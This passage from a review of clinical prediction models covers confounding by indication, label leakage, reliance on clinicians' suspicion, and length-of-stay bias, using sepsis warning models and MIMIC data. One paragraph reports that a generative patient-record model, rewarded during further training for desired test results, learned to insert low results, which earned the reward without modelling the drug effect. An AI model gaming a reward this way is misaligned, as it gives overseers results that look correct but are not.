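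In three successive releases of the MIMIC database, the risk of death rose with blood sodium above the healthy range but started to fall at 150 mEq/L, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest release, staff also gave more water and electrolytes at these high levels. In the same release, the risk of death peaked at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and then fell, while the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. The researchers attribute the stronger reversal in this release than in the previous one to more effective treatment. Over time, jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, although one at 80 remained.

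In the treatment data, care changes at about the levels where the curves bend. This makes the explanation more convincing but does not show that treatment caused the bends. People with long-standing kidney failure can live for years with very high creatinine, whereas a moderately high level in intensive care often means that the kidneys have only just failed. The curve could therefore turn down even if the extra dialysis had no effect. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that giving dialysis to more patients with lower creatinine might save lives. Finding out would require a trial, and they agree that prospective studies are needed to establish cause and effect.

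Some of the jumps fit the theory less well. In the 1980s pneumonia records, the risk of death rises suddenly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. The researchers take this as a sign that doctors were following a threshold, but a helpful treatment that started below 80 should have lowered the risk there, as in the example above.

The way hospitals store data can also distort a model's risk curve. The pneumonia database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and nobody had one between 40 and 120. For blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, it counted values up to 29 as normal. Lengerich and colleagues found a steep rise in risk between 30 and 40, just where the nonzero values begin. Coding probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the oldest MIMIC release shows a similar one between 20 and 35.

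Caruana and colleagues list several more possibilities, including overfitting, unmeasured variables and real changes in people's lives. They found a small jump in pneumonia risk at age 67, which could reflect retirement or a change of health insurance. An apparent fall in risk after 100 is probably noise, because the data contained very few people that old.

Poor documentation can produce a reversal too. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, sorted 18,715 apparent pneumonia cases from a New York hospital into five classes of severity. Patients in the healthiest class died at almost twice the rate of those in the next one. When the researchers read the records, they found that some of these patients had arrived very ill and died in the emergency department before staff could record their symptoms, so apart from the death, their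 records looked like those of healthy patients. Others did not have pneumonia. The reversal almost disappeared when the researchers required a diagnosis code for pneumonia and, for inpatients, a discharge summary, which left 1,935 cases.

An additive model can therefore show that a curve has a suspicious shape, but someone still has to check treatments, coding and individual records to find out why.

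### A useful treatment that looks harmful

The opposite error is confounding by indication, as in the norepinephrine example, where a model can see the treatment but not the severity that led to it. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients. Without treatment, 40% of the severe patients and 5% of the mild ones would die, and treatment cuts deaths by a quarter in both groups. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. These are the expected deaths:

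| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 3.75 (3.75%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| All patients | 900 | 243.75 (27.1%) | 1,100 | 125 (11.4%) |

The treated patients die more than twice as often. An analyst who knew every patient's severity could recover the true effect, for instance by weighting the patients. But the record contains only imperfect signs of severity, and adjusting for these may not be enough.

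In a hypothetical example, a blood test correctly classifies 80% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones, while doctors can tell exactly who is severe. Among patients the test labels severe, 29.2% of the treated and 21.5% of the untreated die. Among those it labels mild, the figures are 21.3% and 6.8%. The treatment still looks harmful in both groups. Adjusting for the test reduces the apparent harm from 15.7 to 11.1 percentage points, but the treatment lowers patients' average risk of death by 5.6 points. A model with hundreds of inputs can make the same mistake if doctors know something important that the inputs do not capture.

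### Drug effects in a generative model

Recent models that generate whole patient records have the same problem. In *FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained a model with 14.5 million parameters that works much like a small language model. It predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a test result, a drug or death, rather than the next word, and how long until it happens. By repeating this step, it can generate a possible future for a patient.

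The researchers tested whether adding a drug to a record changed these futures in the expected direction. For most comparisons, they took 500 MIMIC-IV patients who had received the drug and cut off each record just before the first dose. They made two copies of each shortened record, added the drug to one and a comparison entry to the other, and generated 200 futures from each. During generation, they blocked other drugs of the same class so that the two copies would not end up with similar treatment.

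They then calculated one average difference per patient and tested whether the differences were consistently in one direction. Using one number per patient matters because 200 simulated futures provide less evidence than 200 patients. In an early analysis of warfarin with 200 patients, pooling all the futures gave a *p*-value below 0.0001. The patient-level test gave 0.717, no evidence of an effect, and it took 1,500 patients to detect one.

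For blood tests, the differences below are in fifths of the range of results, so +1 means moving up by one fifth. For deaths, they are in percentage points.

| Drug and outcome | Difference | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, clotting time (INR) | +0.052 | Correct |
| Steroids, blood glucose | +0.119 | Correct |
| Furosemide instead of spironolactone, potassium | −0.061 | Correct |
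| Diuretics, potassium | −0.040 | Correct |
| Blood pressure drugs (vasopressors), death | +6.9 points | Matches prescribing pattern |
| Statins in sepsis, death | −0.4 points | Matches near-null trial |
| Insulin, blood glucose | +0.104 | Wrong |
| Anticoagulants as a class, clotting time (INR) | −0.011 | Wrong |
| Steroids in sepsis, death | +1.4 points | Wrong |
| Statins, blood glucose | +0.012 | Wrong |

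The model reproduced four of the ten expected drug effects. The clearest failure was insulin, which lowers blood glucose in patients but raised it in the generated futures. Doctors give insulin to people whose glucose is high, so high readings often follow an insulin entry in the training records. Starting both copies from the same history does not solve this, because the added entry still changes the model's prediction of the patient's condition. The model had learned how often high glucose follows insulin in ordinary care, which does not show how giving insulin affects glucose.

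The result for steroids in sepsis probably has a similar cause. Doctors tend to give steroids to the sicker sepsis patients, so the model associates steroids with death.

The other two errors are less serious. Anticoagulants include drugs that affect INR in different ways, so combining them may have hidden warfarin's effect. The difference was also too small to distinguish from zero. For statins, the researchers expected no effect on glucose and attributed the small rise to remaining confounding. But trials have linked statins to slightly higher blood sugar, so the model may have been right.

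The results that Sainsbury and colleagues count as correct also need some caution. They accept the higher death rate with vasopressors because it matches how doctors use these drugs, and they acknowledge that it reflects confounding by indication. A doctor who took it as the drugs' effect would be badly misled. Some of the four correct drug effects could also have come partly from confounding. Steroids raise blood glucose, but so does severe illness, and very sick patients are more likely to get steroids. The potassium results are more persuasive, especially the comparison between two diuretics that have opposite effects on potassium.

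The researchers shuffled the order of each patient's earlier events to test whether the model was using the patient's history. This halved the effect of steroids on glucose, from 0.155 to 0.077, and reduced the effect of diuretics on potassium by slightly more. The insulin error barely changed, from 0.047 to 0.054. They conclude that the model uses the patient's history for real drug effects, while the insulin error is a general association from the training data. This conclusion rests on only three comparisons with 200 patients each. The insulin effect had been 0.104 in the main test, so changing the sample of patients made a much bigger difference than shuffling their histories.

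The insulin error also appeared when the researchers trained the model on outpatient records from Stanford, so it isn't limited to intensive care in Boston. On the Stanford records, the model got the direction right in five of seven comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

They also tried to improve the model's predicted drug effects through further training on a separate set of diabetes records, rewarding the model for generating futures with the desired test results. The model predicted the right direction of effect in all three comparisons they checked before this training, and in none of them afterwards. It had learned to insert low test results into the futures of treated patients, which earned the reward without reproducing how the drug works.

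## Does a warning model tell clinicians anything they do not already suspect?

Hospitals use early warning models so that staff can act sooner. But an accurate model may only be detecting that staff have already acted, as with the ten o'clock warning for the invented patient with sepsis.

### Leakage and suspicion

Label leakage occurs when a model uses inputs that reveal the outcome and were not available at the time of prediction. A sepsis forecast made at ten o'clock has this problem if it uses a discharge code or a note that a doctor wrote at noon. Analysts can prevent it by reconstructing what the record contained at ten and excluding everything added later.

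The invented patient's blood culture order from 8:20 would pass this check because it was in the record at ten, but it reflected her doctor's suspicion. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from leakage. A model can depend on a judgement that somebody has already made even when every time stamp is correct. Its accuracy at ten is then a poor guide to its accuracy at 8:05, before the doctor ordered the culture.

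Deleting clinicians' orders from a model's inputs doesn't fully remove information about what they suspect, because lactate results and frequent blood pressure readings can also reveal it. Clinicians' suspicion can also help define the outcome, such as when researchers identify sepsis partly from antibiotic use.

Yang and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the idea that accurate early alerts must be ahead of clinicians. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. At one o'clock, doctors correctly suspect exactly those patients and order a test for each. At two, a model detects the orders and issues an alert for the same patients. At eight, the diagnosis appears in the record. The model has an AUROC of 1 and a lead of six hours over the diagnosis, but it was an hour behind the doctors:

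$$t_{\text{diagnosis}} - t_{\text{alert}} = (t_{\text{suspicion}} - t_{\text{alert}}) + (t_{\text{diagnosis}} - t_{\text{suspicion}})$$

In this example, the model's alert came at 2 p.m., six hours before the diagnosis was recorded but an hour after the doctors suspected it. The whole lead comes from the seven hours between the doctors' suspicion and the recorded diagnosis. If the hospital had taken until midnight to record the diagnosis, the same alert would have appeared to come ten hours early, and neither lead would have involved data leakage.

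### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The best-studied real case is a model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, an American company that sells health record software. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression trained on data from three health care organizations. It uses inputs that include antibiotics to give each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In a validation published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers got 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical centre. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given timely antibiotics. Part of the gap in AUROC comes from how sepsis was defined. A member of the Michigan team said in the university's *Popular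 sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which the team considered imprecise.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined how the model's accuracy depended on timing. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same centre, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each patient, they took the highest score before a cut-off, because in practice the first score above the threshold triggers an alert. They then moved the cut-off earlier:

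| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of a treatment plan | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests counted as signs of a treatment plan. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Most studies count scores up to the time patients meet the criteria, so they still include many scores from after doctors had begun to act. In the last row, about 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, which is no better than flagging patients at random.

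### Why the AUROC fell to 0.47

Kamran and colleagues think part of the explanation is that the model was copying the doctors, but moving the cut-off also changes other things.

One possible reason the model did worse before treatment is that it had less data then. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers divided patients into fifths by the number of orders at the first sign of treatment, the model still did worse before treatment in every fifth, although the gap was smaller where there were more data.

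Taking the highest score also gives patients with sepsis fewer chances to score high. Half of them met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. Patients without sepsis have no time of onset, so their highest score presumably comes from the whole stay. With a score every 20 minutes, that is about 258 scores, compared with 15 for a patient who meets the criteria at five hours. If every score were an independent random number, the patient with sepsis would have the higher maximum in only 15 of 273 comparisons, an AUROC of about 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much weaker, but a useless model could still have an AUROC below 0.5 here, and an earlier cut-off tends to lower the AUROC of any model.

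An earlier cut-off can also change which patients a study compares. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 patients with sepsis are obviously ill on arrival, and a model ranks them above patients without sepsis 95% of the time. The other 40 have subtle signs, and the model ranks them correctly 60% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.81. If doctors order cultures for the obvious cases before the model produces its first score, an evaluation that uses only scores from before recognition excludes those patients, and the AUROC falls to 0.60. This could happen even if the model used only temperature and pulse. Kamran and colleagues limited this problem by including only patients who had a score before any sign of treatment, so the rows of their table cover the same people. Their results therefore don't apply to patients whom doctors recognized on arrival.

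The most useful check was a second, simpler model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment. If the comparison is fair, about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop would have happened without order data. The remaining 0.06 is consistent with the Epic model relying on doctors' suspicion, though the two models also differ in other ways.

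The Epic model's AUROC also depended on the kind of order used as the cut-off. It was 0.53 with the first blood culture order and 0.61 with the first order for fluids. Doctors usually order cultures when they seriously suspect an infection, so this pattern again fits a model that benefits from their suspicion. However, the difference could also arise because tests tend to come before treatment, and earlier prediction is harder.

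These doubts are about why the model failed. Whatever the cause, the model's highest scores before the first relevant order did not identify the patients at this hospital who had sepsis.

### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

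*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits in four American health systems. The researchers used a recognition proxy as the cut-off, meaning a recorded event taken as the time when clinicians began to suspect a problem. This was the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test, or a culture of blood or another body fluid. If no such order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria, the cut-off was the time the patient met them.

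| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before recognition proxy | Median lead over proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The lead times cover only the patients whom the model correctly flagged, at a threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases. Before the criteria were met, the original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits, and the new model scored higher everywhere.

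This is much better than 0.47, and it is good evidence that a model can rank patients usefully before the first of these orders. But the new version may still be using clinicians' behaviour. Its inputs still include drugs and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), and a worried doctor may ask for a scan or a second opinion before ordering cultures. The two studies also differ in their patients and definitions of sepsis, so the difference between 0.47 and 0.80 doesn't measure the improvement.

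The mix of patients probably inflates the model's AUROC at some hospitals. The AUROC was highest at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median visit without sepsis lasted only about five hours. Many of these visits were presumably for minor problems, and such patients are easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. Wong and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that sepsis is easier to predict when it starts outside the hospital, and these two systems had more such cases. When the researchers evaluated every score separately, instead of each patient's highest, the AUROC for sepsis within four hours was between 0.75 and 0.86.

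The study's definition of sepsis causes a more serious problem. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of organ failure together with a suspected infection, and they identified suspected infections from culture orders and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would therefore count as not having it, and an alert would count as a false alarm. A warning would help these patients most, but the study cannot measure how well the model finds them.

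Doctors could also see the alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, it helped create the sepsis case it was then counted as predicting, and the time between the alert and the order was partly the doctor's response time. This bias may be small, because Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, and all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one. But we can't tell from the lead times when doctors would have acted without the alerts.

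A model's lead over the formal criteria is even weaker evidence that it tells clinicians something new. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, the clinicians chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The updated Epic model's median lead over the criteria ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours, so much of that lead could come after an attentive doctor would have started treatment. However, clinicians reading a case description for a survey are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than they would be on a busy ward.

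Even correct early warnings come with many false alarms. At the 60% threshold, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 high scores for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

### How to test who noticed first

Yang and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating such models that starts with the stage of care at which staff will use them. If the purpose is to rank patients whom doctors are already investigating, the model can use the doctors' orders as inputs. If the purpose is to alert doctors before they suspect anything, developers should find out whether each important input comes from routine monitoring, a protocol or someone's concern, and whether it would exist at that stage. They should then measure performance using only predictions made before an event chosen in advance as a proxy for clinicians' recognition of the condition.

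No proxy for clinical suspicion is ideal. A note such as "suspected bile leak" is close to the moment of recognition, but busy doctors write notes late or not at all. Orders have clear time stamps, but some are routine. In the Michigan data, for example, 38% of lactate orders came from standard bundles called order sets, and some of these may not reflect a specific suspicion. Treatment usually comes later than suspicion, and a formal diagnosis can come days later. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several proxies. Even if a model alerts before the earliest proxy, it may not have alerted before the doctor first felt uneasy, since nobody can observe when that happened.

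To support the stronger claim that a model detected a change in a patient's condition before the staff did, a developer needs an independent judgement of when the change became recognizable. In Yang and colleagues' example, reviewers decide whether patients have departed from the expected recovery three days after major pancreatic surgery, using only what was in the record by six in the morning. To prevent hindsight from making the early signs look obvious, the reviewers aren't told what happened next, and the sample includes patients who recovered normally.

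Suppose reviewers see no problem in a patient's record at 4 a.m. but a clear one at 8 a.m., and a doctor orders a scan at noon. An alert at 3 a.m. would be a forecast, because the record did not yet contain enough evidence of a problem. An alert at 6 a.m. would be ambiguous. An alert at 10 a.m. would support the claim that the model detected the problem two hours before the doctor's order, and an alert at 1 p.m. would be late.

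The developer must also show that the model identifies such changes reliably across all patients, with a tolerable number of false alarms, because a model that raised alerts constantly would also look prompt. The model should run silently during the test so that its alerts don't influence the staff.

Yang and colleagues analysed no patient data, so nobody knows yet how practical this is. Expert review takes time, and reviewers may disagree about when a patient stopped recovering as expected. Clinicians' suspicion also affects the evidence reviewers see, since some results exist only because somebody was worried. Timing cannot show where a signal came from either, because a lactate test that a nurse requested out of concern can look exactly like one that a protocol triggered.

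The framework does address the real danger that a model built on clinicians' suspicion will be least reliable where that suspicion is least reliable. In another constructed example from the paper, half of the patients have a condition. One group of doctors judges correctly 90% of the time whether a patient has it, and another group 60% of the time. A model that uses only the doctors' orders, trained on equal numbers of patients from both groups, gives every patient with an order a 75% risk. It is right for 90% of the first group's patients and 60% of the second's. For the second group's patients, whose doctors need help more, its forecasts have a larger average squared error than a constant forecast of 50% would have.

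### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN, the warning system based on nurses' charting, is designed to use clinicians' suspicion. It detects when nurses are watching a patient more closely than the rules require. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours on a ward where the policy is every six. Another nurse might hold back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 instead of the usual 90. Every hour, the model uses such patterns from the past 24 hours to estimate the risk of deterioration in the next 24. It shows the result as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, which all the unit's nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in.

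This model has stronger evidence of benefit than either version of the Epic model, even though by the standard of the previous section it should be of little use, since somebody must already be worried before it can raise an alert. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals to show the score or to continue with usual care. Each unit took part for a year between 2020 and 2022, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

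| | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, so a ratio of 0.644 for death means the CONCERN group had a 35.6% lower risk of dying at any given time. In that group 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the other, or one death avoided for every 250 patients according to NEJM Clinician. The CONCERN group also had shorter stays, averaging 6.6 days against 7.2. Readmissions did not differ significantly.

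A reduction of over a third is surprisingly large for a coloured icon, and the way deaths were counted is a reason for caution. The table includes only each patient's first adverse event, so someone who moved to intensive care and died there counts as a transfer, not a death. More transfers could lower the death count without saving anyone. That effect probably doesn't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so even if all 58 of those extra patients had died, they would not account for the whole drop in deaths. A count of all deaths would still be more convincing.

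The trial also excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate, or who were receiving only comfort care, before any of these events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders with dying patients sooner, more of those patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group, making its death rate look lower. Patients also often moved between units, and the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, which blurs the comparison between the groups.

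### Why passing on a nurse's concern can help

If a warning model has a real benefit, it is most likely because clinicians do not all know the same things. Nurses spend far more time at the bedside than doctors and may notice that a patient has become paler, is slightly confused or takes longer to recover after being turned in bed. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) describes nurses as often recognizing deterioration through intuition rather than routine vital signs.

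Nurses' worries don't always reach the person who can act on them. Nurses record them in places such as chart comments, but colleagues rarely look there, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (2021), which describes the approach behind CONCERN. On paper charts, a nurse could circle a number in red or clip a coloured note to the front, and electronic records have no good equivalent. A doctor covering several wards at night may not know that a nurse has checked one patient four times since midnight, so a warning icon can give the doctor new information even when the nurse already suspects a problem.

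Yang and colleagues prove that if a model's extra information comes entirely from a clinician's recorded actions, and those actions reflect only the clinician's judgement and the model's other inputs, then its output adds nothing to what that clinician and those inputs already provide. The proof does not apply to another clinician who lacks that knowledge, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that communicating an existing judgement can be valuable. The early Epic model was less likely to be useful when it used an antibiotic order to warn the doctor who had written it.

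The rise in intensive care transfers fits this explanation, because doctors who learn of a problem sooner can move the patient sooner. Later analyses by the same team, summarized on Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page, give it some support. Among 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, patients from CONCERN units died less often than those from usual-care units. However, CONCERN may have led doctors to transfer less severely ill patients, who would have died less often anyway. Another analysis found that earlier transfer after a rise in the score was associated with lower odds of death, but it included only 54 patients.

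The trial did not measure what doctors already knew when the icon changed colour, so the evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Staff on the CONCERN units also had training and a visible reminder to think about deterioration, which might have helped regardless of how good the score was. The trial compared the system only with usual care, so it cannot show whether a score based on vital signs and blood tests would have done as well if displayed in the same way.

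A system like this could also change the behaviour it depends on. A nurse who sees a yellow icon may check the patient more often, and the extra checks could turn the icon red. The researchers had planned to update the model every three months in case nurses' documentation changed, but they dropped this plan after an interim analysis at the first site showed that no update was necessary. CONCERN also depends on nurses having time to notice and respond to small changes. If a ward is so short of staff that nobody makes extra checks, a patient who is getting worse may keep a green icon.

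## How does length of stay distort training and testing?

Illness affects how long a patient stays in hospital, and the length of the stay limits what the record can contain. Someone who spends three weeks in intensive care has hundreds of hours of vital signs, dozens of blood tests and many chances to get a new drug or set off an alarm. A short record can belong to a patient who died after ten hours or to one who recovered overnight. Stays also depend on things other than illness. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*, a review of prediction models, notes that being ready to leave is probably different from actually leaving. The invented sepsis patient, for example, may have spent her extra night in the unit only because the ward had no bed.

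Nobody knows how long a hospital stay will be until it ends. But researchers work with finished records, and can easily let the length of stay affect a model's inputs, which patients they include or how they score its predictions.

### More hours, more false alarms

Many studies judge a warning model by each patient's highest score, as the Michigan study of the first Epic model did. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of a false alarm every hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* hours is:

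$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If two patients each have a 1% chance of triggering an alert in any given hour, independent of other hours, the chance of at least one alert is 21% for a one-day stay and 91% for a ten-day stay.

The effect on AUROC depends on which patients have more hours of scores. If a model produces only random numbers, a patient with *m* scores has a higher maximum than a patient with *n* scores with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). If everyone who died had stayed ten days and everyone who survived had stayed one, their maximum scores would predict death with an AUROC of 0.91. The distortion is much smaller with real scores, and in sepsis studies it often lowers the AUROC, as it may have in Michigan, because patients without sepsis usually have more hours of scores.

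### One sepsis model, tested three ways

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) shows how much such choices matter in real data. The researchers trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV to estimate, every hour, the risk that sepsis would begin within the next six hours. They tested it on other MIMIC-IV patients and on 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital in Berlin, of which 4,134 (10.3%) involved sepsis. They scored the same predictions in three ways:

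- Continuous evaluation uses every hourly score before sepsis begins, and asks whether the hours just before onset have higher scores than other hours. The researchers weighted the scores so that long stays didn't count for more.
- Fixed-horizon evaluation uses one score per patient, from six hours before onset.
- Peak-score evaluation uses each patient's highest score before onset.

Patients without sepsis have no onset time, so the researchers had to choose where to end their records. One option was the last hour of data, at discharge or after seven days. The other was to match stay lengths. They paired each patient without sepsis at random with a sepsis patient whose onset came no later than the end of the first patient's record, then cut that record at the same number of hours after admission as the onset.

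Without matching, continuous evaluation gave an AUROC of 0.84 on MIMIC-IV and 0.67 in Berlin. Fixed-horizon evaluation gave a slightly higher figure than continuous evaluation on MIMIC-IV, but only 0.61 in Berlin. So the most flattering method in Boston was the least flattering in Berlin. Matching then changed the AUROC as follows:

| Evaluation | Change on MIMIC-IV | Change in Berlin |
|---|---|---|
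| Continuous | −0.06 | Little change |
| Fixed horizon | −0.14 | Little change |
| Peak score | +0.04 | +0.08 |

The peak-score results improved because matching gave patients without sepsis fewer hours to reach a high score by chance. Results from the other two methods fell on MIMIC-IV because matching removed the hours before discharge, when most patients are stable and a model can easily classify them as low risk. Fixed-horizon results fell most, presumably because without matching this method uses only a score from six hours before the end of the record for patients without sepsis. The reason matching made so little difference to these two methods in Berlin is less clear. Perhaps the model was worse at detecting recovery there.

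The researchers prefer continuous evaluation without matching because a real warning system monitors patients from admission to discharge. This is a reasonable way to estimate performance over the whole stay. But a correct low score for a patient who is about to go home is of little use to staff, and such hours seem to account for about 0.06 of the AUROC on MIMIC-IV. Reporting results both with and without matching would show how much of a model's performance comes from easy cases.

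It is also hard to judge from an AUROC how much work the alarms would create. At a threshold that caught 80% of the hours before sepsis, Berlin patients without sepsis would have set off 0.55 alarms an hour, or about 13 a day. Silencing the system for four hours after each alarm would have reduced this to about three a day.

Length of stay may also have affected who counted as having sepsis. The Berlin data had no culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. A patient who died of sepsis on the second day could therefore have counted as not having it.

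The researchers also tried predicting sepsis up to 100 hours ahead, when specific signs of it are unlikely. The AUROC fell towards 0.5 on the Berlin data but stayed higher on the Boston data (MIMIC-IV). They suggest the model may have learned general signs of poor health or patterns specific to the Boston hospital. Selection could also contribute, because the test could include only patients with long enough records.

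### Counting back from the end

A more obvious error is to choose each patient's data by counting back from death or discharge. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, tried this on 49,909 admissions from an older release of MIMIC. A simple model predicting death in hospital 24 hours before the end of the stay reached an AUROC of 0.963. The task is easy because patients about to go home usually look much better than patients about to die. It is also impossible in practice, because doctors don't know in advance when a stay will end. The model did much worse when the researchers tested it 12 hours after admission.

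They also trained models to make repeated predictions during a stay and tested them at regular times counted from admission. The model trained on examples timed the same way scored 0.882, compared with 0.831 for one trained on examples timed by counting back from the end. The unrealistic setup therefore produced a worse model as well as misleading test results.

Daily predictions cause another problem in training, because a patient who stays 60 days contributes about 30 times as many examples as one who stays two. When Sherman and colleagues drew six examples at random from each patient's stay, the AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.900. Length of stay also affects these figures, because the researchers counted a patient as positive if any score crossed the threshold, a form of peak-score evaluation.

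In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) use childbirth to demonstrate the general problem. They trained models on one month of insurance claims from three months before delivery, when the claims included a lot of pregnancy care. The models did well on test data chosen the same way, but much worse when they had to use January claims to predict who would give birth that year, because many of the women were not yet pregnant. A neural network beat logistic regression on the artificial test but did worse on the realistic one, so improving a model on the wrong task can make it less useful.

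### Decisions to stop treatment

The last days of a record may contain a decision to stop treatment, and such decisions precede a large share of deaths in intensive care. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* covers 136,236 admissions in the eICU database. Within a day of admission, 9.9% of patients had a recorded limit on treatment, such as an order not to resuscitate, and these patients accounted for a third of all deaths. Of the 0.6% who were receiving comfort measures alone, 74.1% died in hospital, compared with the 39.6% predicted from their APACHE scores.

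The gap may partly come from information that doctors had but the score did not include, though stopping treatment can also hasten death. Either way, a model that predicts death from a comfort-care order mostly reflects a decision that staff and family have already made. This can happen even when inputs are correctly timed, as it does when orders reveal a doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, describe an extreme case where a model predicts death as staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. They suggest counting either death or contact with palliative care as the outcome, so that the model has to make its prediction before the decision. However, the outcome then includes some survivors. About a quarter of the comfort-care patients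 in the eICU data left hospital alive.

Another option is to build separate models for different stages of care. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease* presents one model without resuscitation orders and palliative care as predictors, for use early in a stay, and a fuller model for later discussions about the goals of care.

### Codes from after discharge

After a patient leaves, trained coders read the notes and assign diagnosis codes, mainly for billing. The codes describe the whole stay. Someone who arrives with unexplained stomach pain, turns out to have appendicitis and dies after a cardiac arrest may have a code for each, but on the first day only the pain was known. MIMIC includes the final list of codes but not when staff made each diagnosis.

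In December 2025, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues showed in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that models can predict death in hospital from an admission's diagnosis codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 2.0% of which ended in death, and gave the models no vital signs, test results or drugs. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, boosted trees 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. Published models that used much more of the record scored lower.

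The codes the models relied on show why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for brain death by 113 and a code for palliative care by 98. A code for superficial injury to the cornea was among the more important inputs to the boosted trees. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is stable enough for these problems to matter. If so, this code too reflects the care process.

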